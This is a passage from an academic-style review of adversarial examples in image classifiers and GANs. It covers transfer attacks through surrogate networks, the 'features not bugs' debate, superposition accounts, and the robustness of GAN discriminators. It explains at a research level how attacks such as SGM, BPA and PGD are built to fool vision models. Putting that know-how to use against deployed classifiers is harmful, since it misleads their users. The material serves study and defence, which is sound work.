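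LinBP's 23-point lead over SGM disappeared in the 2026 benchmark, where LinBP averages 46.6% and SGM 46.5%. LinBP is much better on VGG-16 (87.7%), no different on ViT (18.9%) and worse on PiT, another transformer (22.7% against SGM's 33.5%). The benchmark's wider choice of victim models explains only part of the change, because LinBP's lead also shrank on Inception-v3, which both studies attacked, from 26 points in 2020 to less than two in 2026. The benchmark uses ten steps instead of 300 and adds momentum, and either change could have helped SGM more than LinBP.

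The backward propagation attack (BPA), from Wang, Tong and He in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023), goes about it more gently. It replaces the ReLU's derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1, with the derivative of a smooth curve called SiLU:

s(x) × (1 + x × (1 − s(x))), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For an input of −0.5, ReLU passes back none of the gradient and BPA passes back 26%. For an input of 0.5, ReLU passes back all of it and BPA passes back 74%.

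BPA makes a similar change to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Ordinary backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that value, even if the second-largest mattered almost as much. BPA divides the gradient with a softmax, which at its standard setting would split it about 52 to 48 between values of 2.0 and 1.9.

Wang, Tong and He found that transfer got worse when they randomly deleted parts of the gradient and better when they restored what the ReLUs or max-pooling had cut. Their method, BPA, averages 66.5% in the 2026 benchmark, 20 points above SGM, with 96.9% on VGG-16 and 41.4% on ViT. It does this without favouring the skip connections.

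### Networks without skip connections

*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), whose team included Wu and others from the 2020 paper, extended SGM to other kinds of surrogate. Transformers were the easy case because each ViT block has two modules, attention and a small fully connected network, each with its own skip connection. The block's derivative is again a product of two factors of the form 1 + F′, and the attacker multiplies both F′ terms by γ.

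The gains were smaller than on ResNets. With ViT-B as the surrogate and γ = 0.6, SGM raised PGD's success rate from 16.3% to 21.0% on VGG-16 and from 26.0% to 32.6% on TNT-S, another transformer. Adding SGM to TGR, an attack designed for transformers, raised the success rate on TNT-S by less than two points.

They then tried Inception-v3, which has no skip connections. Its blocks send their input through parallel branches with different numbers of convolutional layers. The example that Wang, Mo and colleagues work through has four branches, with one, one, two and three layers. Multiplying the gradient by γ = 0.6 at every layer scales the branches by 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, so the short branches count for more. PGD's success rate on VGG-16 rose from 29.7% to 45.4%.

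Wang, Mo and colleagues present this as a wider use of the method and call such short routes "generalized" skip connections. But it undercuts the original claim, because if favouring short paths helps just as readily in a network without skip connections, the useful property is path length, and skip connections are only one way to provide short paths.

They also give a very limited proof, which covers a network with two inputs and a single residual block, under conditions on the block's derivatives. In that case, some γ below 1 aligns the attack with the direction that leads away from the training data at least as well as γ = 1 does. Earlier work had linked this alignment to better transfer. The proof doesn't identify that γ or cover a network of 50 layers.

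Some rows in their tables look unreliable. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD fools ResNet-152 on 54.5% of the images and PGD with SGM on 99.98%, a rate one would expect from a white-box attack, so that whole row may belong to a different surrogate. In the results for ViT-B, two rows for different attacks are identical almost to the last digit. Other rows look sound and also show SGM improving transfer. In a targeted attack from ResNet-50 that directly raises the chosen class's score, SGM increased the success rate on VGG-16 from 37.9% to 63.5%. It again did little against adversarial training, where the gains were mostly between half a point and four points.

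### Are residual networks easier victims?

All of this concerns skip connections in the surrogate, which the attacker chooses. If a company removed them from its own classifier, attackers could still make adversarial examples on a ResNet. Skip connections would be a weakness in the system under attack only if networks that have them were easier to fool.

The 2020 results allow one rough comparison, between Inception-v4, which has no skip connections, and Inception-ResNet-v2, a related design that does. SGM examples from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v4 on 48.6% of the images and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 45.4%. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the rates were 58.8% and 55.0%. Inception-ResNet-v2 was slightly harder to fool both times, but the two networks differ in other ways, and the rates include any mistakes they would have made without an attack. VGG-19, the easiest undefended network to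 fool in the table above, also has no skip connections. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests, ResNets were no easier to fool than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

Skip connections don't prevent a network from becoming robust, since the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a 94-layer Wide ResNet. Wu and colleagues observed that, within each family, adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates with more skip connections, but those networks were also deeper, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. With plain PGD, the success rate against Inception-v3 rose only slightly, from 22.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate to 26.6% with ResNet-152. The 34-layer networks that He and colleagues built with and without skip connections would allow a cleaner test, both as surrogates and as targets.

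Li, He and Lin (2020) took a more constructive approach in *Implicit Euler Skip Connections* and redesigned the connection to make the network itself more robust. A residual block has the same form as a step of Euler's method for solving differential equations, which adds to the current state a correction computed at that state. The implicit version computes the correction at the next state instead:

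z(i+1) = z(i) + F(z(i+1))

An implicit block is often more stable. If F′ is −3, an ordinary block multiplies a small disturbance by 1 + F′ = −2, doubling its size, while an implicit one multiplies it by 1/(1 − F′) = 0.25. But if F′ is 0.8, the ordinary block multiplies it by 1.8 and the implicit one by 5. Li, He and Lin reported that ResNets with connections modelled on the implicit method withstood attacks better than ordinary ResNets of the same size. Many defences of that period lost accuracy under AutoAttack, so the gain would have to hold up under AutoAttack before it meant much. It would also help only the victim model, because an attacker can still use an ordinary ResNet as the surrogate.

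## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: why examples transfer

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes transfer to the training data, specifically to non-robust features that separately trained networks have in common. Momentum, image transformations and altered gradients make transfer more frequent, but they do not explain why a perturbation computed from one network's weights fools a different network at all.

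On the competing view, an adversarial example is a bug, an accident of how one network fit its training images. If someone alters a picture of a dog until a network labels it "frog", the two views disagree about what the alteration contains. If it consists of real frog patterns, a new network should be able to learn something about frogs from it, but if it only exploits an accident in the first network, there is nothing to learn.

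### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is still at least γ, for some γ above zero.
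- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.5. If the worst perturbation within the budget lowers the average by 0.1, it is still 0.4 and the feature is robust. At a larger budget, the worst perturbation might lower the average by 0.8, to −0.3. The same feature would then be non-robust, because it would point to the wrong class on average.

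Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. For example, each image could consist of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift the second number by 0.2 cuts that to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84.1% of the time, or 78.8% if the attacker shifts that number by 0.2.

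Ordinary training moves the weight toward 40, because the loss measures accuracy but not how easily someone could change the number. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian case, adversarial training treats the narrow number as more uncertain than it is, which lowers its weight. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of these data would both rely mainly on the second number, so the same shift would fool both.

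### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 has six steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Give each training image a new class, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 predict the new class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that would change each by about 2.3/255.
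4. Store the altered image with the new class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on nine groups of ImageNet categories, such as dogs, birds and insects.

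| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet column is harder to read, because 118 of the 203 categories in the nine groups are dogs.)

The next-class version is the stricter test. Its pictures of dogs still look like dogs to a person but are labelled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible content would call an ordinary test dog a frog. The new network's predictions matched these shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images and the correct labels on 43.7%, so the perturbations influenced what it learned more than the visible content did.

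A control experiment used perturbations made with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions barely change under perturbations this small. This time the new network scored 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones. The effect therefore depends on perturbations that change the first network's predictions, and relabelling alone doesn't produce it.

This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that are useful for classifying real images. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on them.

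### Images without the fragile patterns

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They used an adversarially trained, or robust, network to rebuild every CIFAR-10 training image. For each one, they started from another randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until the numbers entering the robust network's last layer matched those for the original. The rebuilt image kept the original's label. Because the starting image has nothing to do with that label, any pattern in it that the robust network ignores can't help predict the label.

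They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. For comparison, they also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
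| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |

AutoAttack didn't exist yet, but the researchers ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different loss. Accuracy under attack levelled off at about 48% at the smaller perturbation budget. This is well below what adversarial training achieves, though ordinary training on the original images gives almost no robustness.

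The result also shows that a ResNet's architecture, including its skip connections, can't by itself guarantee fragility. The new networks were still ResNets, and ordinary training on the changed images made them fairly robust. The architecture could still affect how readily a network picks up fragile patterns. The robustness also depended on adversarial training, because the network used to rebuild the images had been trained that way.

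### Learning and transfer

If shared non-robust features cause transfer, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the architectures that are best at learning its features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. They also attacked normally trained versions of the same architectures with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test tended to be fooled more often in the second, and the pattern also appeared with targeted attacks.

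The prediction was specific and correct, but only five points support it. Architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 could do well in the first test and badly in the second for reasons largely unrelated to the data.

### Bugs that don't transfer

Three months after the paper came out, the online journal Distill published six comments on it, with replies, in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The most direct challenge was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

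Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the loss for the wrong class on the network f under attack. Nakkiran added a second term, computed on ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀:

loss(f(x), wrong class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ(x), correct class)

Lowering the sum produces an image that f misclassifies and the ten other models still classify correctly. All eleven were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to make them.

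| Attack | Success on f (%) | Transfer to a new network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 |

He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of image. A new network trained on his ℓ∞ images scored 2.5% against the correct labels and 75.9% against the shifted ones. It had learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would have.

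Nakkiran also made a dataset without any fragile pattern. The images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from overfitting to the noisy labels.

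In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT team accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs wouldn't eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view. His perturbations don't transfer between models, and training on them doesn't help a model classify ordinary images. When the team added his dataset to their plot of how well models learn from perturbed images against how well the perturbations transfer, it fell on the trend line.

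That is a fair point, and it makes the link between transfer and shared features more convincing. But the result is less surprising than it sounds, because every network was a ResNet-18 and the second term penalised what the ResNet-18s had in common. Nakkiran showed that a network has many weaknesses that other networks don't share within the same perturbation budget, even though plain PGD tends to find shared ones.

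Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment also complicates one of the team's arguments. They stressed that networks trained on their next-class images relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible ones, scoring 43.7% against the correct labels and 16.2% against the shifted ones. With plain PGD and an ℓ∞ budget, Nakkiran's network relied more on the visible patterns, scoring 23.7% against the correct labels and 40.4% against the shifted ones. The fragile patterns were still useful, but which kind a network relies on more evidently depends on the set-up.

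### Leaks, copies and definitions

In the random-label version, the perturbations can make robust features slightly predictive of the label. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but shifting it up by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and down by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog" creates a weak correlation that a network can learn from. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The next-class version avoids this problem because its robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong label and a small shift can't reverse that, so its accuracies are better evidence even though they are lower.

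Eric Wallace, another of the commentators, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. He showed that networks can also learn from a model's ordinary mistakes, without any adversarial perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the same mechanism explains both results. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Copying helps on new photographs only if the copied patterns are useful there. This answers Wallace's objection, but it also means that learning from wrong labels is less specific to adversarial examples than the first reports suggested.

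Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, since for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on perturbed images. Goh (2019) made a related objection in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. If a robust, useful feature is added to a fragile, useless one, the sum can count as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. The MIT team conceded that their definition allows this, but argued that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the perturbed images would fail on ordinary ones. This argument supports the experimental claim but leaves "non-robust feature" without a satisfactory definition.

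### Boundaries and dimples

Other accounts explain adversarial examples by the shape of the boundary between classes. According to the boundary-tilting account of 2016, overfitting can place the boundary very close to the images in directions in which real images hardly vary. If this were the full explanation, perturbations would contain nothing useful for classifying new images, and the next-class experiment should have failed.

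Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST that an adversarial example can transfer if it goes far enough past the surrogate's decision boundary to cross the victim's as well. This explains when examples transfer, but not why separately trained networks have boundaries in nearly the same place. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that shared non-robust features are the reason, so the two accounts are compatible.

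Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offered a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Natural images fill a thin, low-dimensional sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Early in training, they argue, the classifier's decision boundary moves until it lies almost flat against this sheet. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each image is on the correct side. Because the dimples are shallow, a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. The step looks like noise because it leads away from natural images. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. Shamir and colleagues also use this geometry to explain, without relying on non-robust features, why training on mislabelled adversarial images can work.

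The dimpled picture doesn't explain transfer on its own. The boundary runs close to the sheet, and its dimples might leave cats above it and dogs below in one network, and the reverse in another. A downward push that turns a cat into a dog for the first network would then move it further into the cat region for the second. Thousands of directions lead off the sheet, so two networks would share one only if their data or architecture favoured it. Nakkiran's results fit this reading. He describes his method as an attempt to step only off the sheet, and his examples don't transfer, but he illustrates the idea with a sketch and doesn't measure where the images end up.

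### More features than dimensions

A newer account attributes adversarial examples to how a network stores features. A layer with 512 outputs can represent far more than 512 features if it assigns each one a direction and lets the directions overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are active in any one image, so the overlaps usually cause little interference. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, in a combination that makes the interference add up.

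Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack for small networks that squeeze evidence for k classes through fewer than k dimensions. Let the matrix E map the inputs to the compressed layer, and let w(j) be the direction along which the network reads the score for class j. The perturbation with a limited ℓ2 length that does most to raise class k over class j is proportional to

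Eᵀ (w(k) − w(j))

Each input moves according to how its direction aligns with the difference between the two classes, even if the input is evidence for neither class.

A network might represent four classes in two dimensions as the directions right, up, left and down. An input has evidence of 0.6, 0.35, 0 and 0.1 for these classes, in that order. Left cancels right and down cancels up, so the scores for "right" and "up" are 0.6 and 0.25. To turn "right" into "up", the formula lowers the evidence for "right" and "down" by 0.1 each and raises the evidence for "up" and "left" by the same amount. The evidence is now 0.5, 0.45, 0.1 and 0. "Right" still has the most evidence, but the scores are 0.4 and 0.45, so the network classifies the input as "up". With four dimensions, one for each class, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.45, and the classification would stay correct.

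PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The average cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

On this account, adversarial examples should transfer between networks that have the same arrangement of directions, apart from a rotation. Rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged, so the best perturbations are exactly the same. The data should influence the arrangement, because features that often occur together interfere least if training keeps their directions from overlapping. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of artificial data. With independent features, the arrangement differed from run to run and 5% of the examples transferred. With features that occurred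 in pairs, 33% transferred. With a cyclic pattern that allowed only one arrangement, 98% transferred.

These transfer rates come from toy networks. For images, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack aimed at one class would affect the others. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded against the wider network, so overlap can't be the main cause there. Networks trained from different starting weights did develop similar overlaps, as transfer would require.

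Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, so they instead trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The more robust the ResNet-18 was, the smaller the reconstruction error.

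Ilyas and colleagues' account offers another explanation for the smaller errors, although Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. If adversarial training makes a network ignore many fragile patterns, there are fewer features to rebuild, whether or not their directions overlapped. Both accounts also imply that networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses. They differ on where fragility lies, because in the superposition account the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. Varying the overlap in full-sized ResNets while keeping the data fixed, then measuring transfer, would help distinguish the two accounts.

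### Slightly robust surrogates

If examples transfer because they use patterns that networks share, an attacker should do better with a surrogate that has few weaknesses other networks lack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found this for targeted attacks in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They adversarially trained surrogates against very small perturbations. Examples made on these surrogates caused other networks to predict the attacker's chosen label much more often than examples from undefended surrogates did, even when the surrogate was convolutional and the attacked network was a transformer.

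How well a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer depends on how robust it is. A little adversarial training probably removes the most fragile patterns, which tend to be peculiar to one network, and leaves many that undefended networks share. A strongly robust network relies on fewer patterns, so its examples miss much of what an undefended victim responds to. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' results at 4/255, where a defended surrogate did much worse than an undefended one against undefended victims. Their ten CIFAR-10 surrogates showed no clear relation between robustness and transfer. But those networks came from a leaderboard for defences at 8/255, so the comparison probably missed the lower levels of robustness at which Springer and colleagues saw transfer improve.

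### Robust networks and human categories

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. Reznik and colleagues tested whether a network without non-robust features sorts images as people do, using four of the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from their robustness comparison: the ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

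They searched for images that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently. An optimiser adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, until one classifier gave a high probability to, for example, "lion" and the other to "race car". Searching among a GAN's outputs kept the images object-like, whereas changing pixels directly often produces unrecognisable patterns. The team made 1,008 such images from eight classes, and 60 people chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per image.

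Each classifier agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to set it against another. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's own choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores follow partly from the design. Whenever a person sides with one classifier, the other is wrong, so the four had to average about 50%. The design did not force them to score alike, however, and none did clearly better than the rest, as one would have if its categories matched people's.

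Classifiers that weren't used to make the images give a fairer comparison. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust networks didn't agree with people noticeably more often. The images are unusual by design, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

These images lie far outside the perturbation budget of 4/255 that the networks were trained against, and adversarial training doesn't determine where a decision boundary should lie at that distance. A robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, only has to stay predictive under a small perturbation, and people may not use it at all. The lower agreement for classifiers that the search targeted also suggests that each robust network still has weaknesses that others don't share, much as Nakkiran found for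 ordinary ResNet-18s.

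## Weaknesses inside a GAN: the discriminator and the encoder

In the original GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues worried that a generator might fool its discriminator with something like an adversarial example instead of a realistic image. Liu and Hsieh (2018) argued in *Rob-GAN* that this slows GAN training and that training the discriminator adversarially would speed it up.

### Fooling the discriminator with a tiny update

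Suppose the discriminator scores generated images near 0, and the generator's next update raises the score to nearly 1. Write L_D for the most that the discriminator's output can change per unit of change in the image, and L_G for the most that the generated image can change per unit of change in the generator's weights. Then, roughly,

1 ≤ L_D × L_G × (size of the change in the weights)

and the weights must change by at least 1/(L_D × L_G). If L_G is 1, the smallest possible change is 1 for a discriminator with L_D = 1, but only 0.01 for one with L_D = 100. A tiny update may be enough to fool a fragile discriminator, and the images need hardly improve. The discriminator then learns to reject the new pattern, the generator finds another, and the two can go on like this for a long time.

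The inequality only gives the smallest update that could work. It doesn't show that the generator finds that update, or that a larger one would produce better images. Liu and Hsieh say the inequality validates their hypothesis, but validation has to come from the experiments.

### Rob-GAN

In Rob-GAN, PGD alters each real image before the discriminator receives it, and the discriminator learns to classify the altered image correctly. Generated images are not altered. This only partly fits the argument, which was about small changes that make a generated image pass as real. The protection may carry over to generated images once they resemble real ones, but Liu and Hsieh tested only the robustness of the discriminator's class labels, not of its classification of images as real or generated.

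The discriminator has class labels because Liu and Hsieh built on AC-GAN, an earlier design whose discriminator also classifies the object in the image. AC-GAN's discriminator must learn to classify generated images too, even those too poor to classify. Rob-GAN instead trains the discriminator's class output on real images only. After the joint training, Rob-GAN trains only that output for a few more steps, on perturbed real and generated images, which turns the discriminator into an ordinary robust classifier.

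Liu and Hsieh expected the generated images to help the classifier as well. When they adversarially trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the gradient of its loss stayed small on the training images but kept growing on test images. Adversarial training had made the classifier robust around its training images but hardly anywhere else, and a generator can supply as many extra training images as needed.

Liu and Hsieh compared Rob-GAN's images with those from SN-GAN, then a leading method, on 143 ImageNet classes. They used the inception score, which is high if a trained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN within 25 epochs (passes through the data) at 64 by 64 pixels and within 50 at 128 by 128. They report that adding the attack made training converge three to seven times as fast.

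Counting epochs flatters the method, because PGD makes each epoch slower. The new loss also improved the images, so robustness can't take all the credit for beating SN-GAN. But the attack helped when the loss stayed the same, which is the comparison that matters for the hypothesis. (The inception score itself comes from an undefended classifier, so it isn't a perfect referee in a dispute about fragile classifiers.)

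Liu and Hsieh compared their classifier with a baseline, the same network trained with ordinary adversarial training. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, and their budgets are converted below to fractions of the full brightness range.

| PGD budget, 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 | Adversarial training (%) | Rob-GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.05 | 32.4 |
| About 1.3/255 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
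| About 2.6/255 | 12.52 | 19.1 |
| About 3.8/255 | 8.32 | 13.7 |

Rob-GAN is more accurate than the baseline in every row, but it isn't clearly more robust relative to its clean accuracy. At 3.8/255, the baseline keeps 41% of its clean accuracy and Rob-GAN keeps 42%. The extra images seem to have improved the classifier overall, including its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 29.6% to 36.4%. All of these robustness figures come from PGD alone and predate AutoAttack, so they are upper limits on the true robustness.

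Liu and Hsieh's experiments used images no larger than 128 by 128 pixels, and they lacked the hardware for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experiments therefore can't establish how fragile the discriminators of later, larger GANs are, or those that developers now use to train fast diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in only a few steps.

### Limiting the slope

Two common ways of stabilising GAN training limit the same weakness, although neither began as a defence against attacks. Both aim for a discriminator that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that

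|D(x) − D(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

for any two images x and x′. Its output can never change by more than the ℓ2 distance between them.

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows as the length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input moves away from 1. Training computes the penalty only at sampled images, so the gradient can still be large elsewhere. Spectral normalisation, the "SN" in SN-GAN, instead divides each layer's weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector. Three layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3 could together magnify a perturbation 27 times. After the division, each layer stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1, and so does the whole stack, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

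How much protection does this give? A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each moves by 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

4/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.87

so the output of a 1-Lipschitz discriminator moves by at most about 0.87, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. It moves that far only if the gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over all the values. Random changes of the same size would typically move the output by 0.016 or less.

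How much 0.87 matters depends on the gap between the scores of real and generated images. If real images score 10 points higher, the perturbation hardly matters, but if they score only 0.5 higher, it can reverse which scores higher. The gap tends to shrink during training, because the average scores can't differ by more than the average distance between real and generated images when they are paired as closely as possible, and a good generator makes that distance small. The attacker's 0.87 stays the same during training, but it is larger for larger images, reaching about 6.1 at 224 by 224 pixels.

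Skip connections weaken the guarantee further. If the layers in a residual block stretch distances by a factor of at most 1, the block's output z + F(z) can still stretch them by a factor of up to 2, because the skip path adds the input z to the layers' output. Ten such blocks could stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to 1,024. A trained network may never approach this worst case, but normalising every layer doesn't by itself make a residual discriminator 1-Lipschitz.

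Liu and Hsieh object to the limit for the opposite reason. They argue that a discriminator whose slope must be small everywhere may be unable to represent the distinctions it needs. They prefer adversarial training, which encourages a small slope only near real images and guarantees nothing about the slope between them.

### Reversed feedback

A robust response to perturbed pixels doesn't protect a GAN if something corrupts the score on its way to the generator. Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018), in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, worked out what happens if the generator receives 1 − D(x) instead of D(x) with probability p, while the discriminator goes on learning from correct data. With the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises

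2 × JS − log 4 − p × (KL(data, generated) + KL(generated, data))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original GAN analysis. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also measures how far apart two distributions are, but has no upper limit. The last term, which rewards the generator for moving away from the data, can therefore outweigh the first for any p above zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the original GAN isn't robust even to rare reversals.

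Suppose half the real images are cats and half are dogs. At p = 0.1, a generator that makes almost only cats does better than a perfect one if fewer than about one in 5,400 of its images is a dog. At p = 0.01, the threshold drops to one in 10³⁷. Rare reversals can still do harm at the start of training, because an untrained generator makes neither cats nor dogs. If its images don't overlap with the real ones, the KL terms are infinite, and in theory training does not push it to improve. The effect should be milder in practice, because a real discriminator is never optimal.

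The trouble comes from the logarithm, which goes to minus infinity as a score approaches zero. If the loss uses D − 0.5 instead, the average feedback is

(1 − p) × (D − 0.5) + p × (0.5 − D) = (1 − 2p) × (D − 0.5)

With this symmetry, reversing one score in ten weakens the signal by a fifth but does not change its direction. Xu and colleagues prove that if both networks use such a loss, the best generator still reproduces the data under any corruption that leaves more than half of the feedback intact. The Wasserstein GAN, for which researchers developed the gradient penalty, also has a linear loss, and they suggest that this may be part of why it works well.

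### Using a discriminator to check data

Developers normally keep a GAN's generator after training and discard the discriminator. Smutny (2025) tried to use the discriminator to check training data for mislabeled images and for perturbations planted to change what a classifier learns. He trained a separate GAN for each MNIST digit, using 1,000 examples of that digit. The discriminator for 0, for instance, should give high scores to clean zeros and low scores to everything else.

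He tested each discriminator on 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the others. The discriminator for 0 separated the two groups clearly. The one for 5 separated them with some overlap, which was the most common result. The one for 4 failed because it scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s, so a 9 labeled "4" would pass the check.

The formula for the best discriminator, p_data / (p_data + p_g), explains why this can happen. For a discriminator trained on 4s, both densities are close to zero at a 9, because the data contains no 9s and a reasonable generator produces none. The ratio is then effectively 0/0, so training doesn't determine the discriminator's output for a 9, and a 9 shares enough strokes with a 4 to score well by accident.

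Smutny's second test mixed 1,000 clean images of the right digit with 1,000 perturbed ones. The discriminators caught every perturbed image once the perturbation size reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit, which is far above the 4/255 common in attacks on photographs. He set the threshold at the average score of clean images, so the discriminators presumably flag about half of those too. With a threshold of zero, they performed poorly on perturbations below 0.1. Smutny recommends them only as a first filter alongside other methods, but one test on MNIST is a little too thin to support even that. An attacker with access to the discriminator could also adjust a planted image until its score rose. Rob-GAN was meant to reduce this weakness.

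### Searching for a high score and drawing a sample

A trained generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, without using the discriminator. The image is usually typical of the training data. A face-making GAN produces an ordinary face even when every random input is set to zero, the single most likely value.

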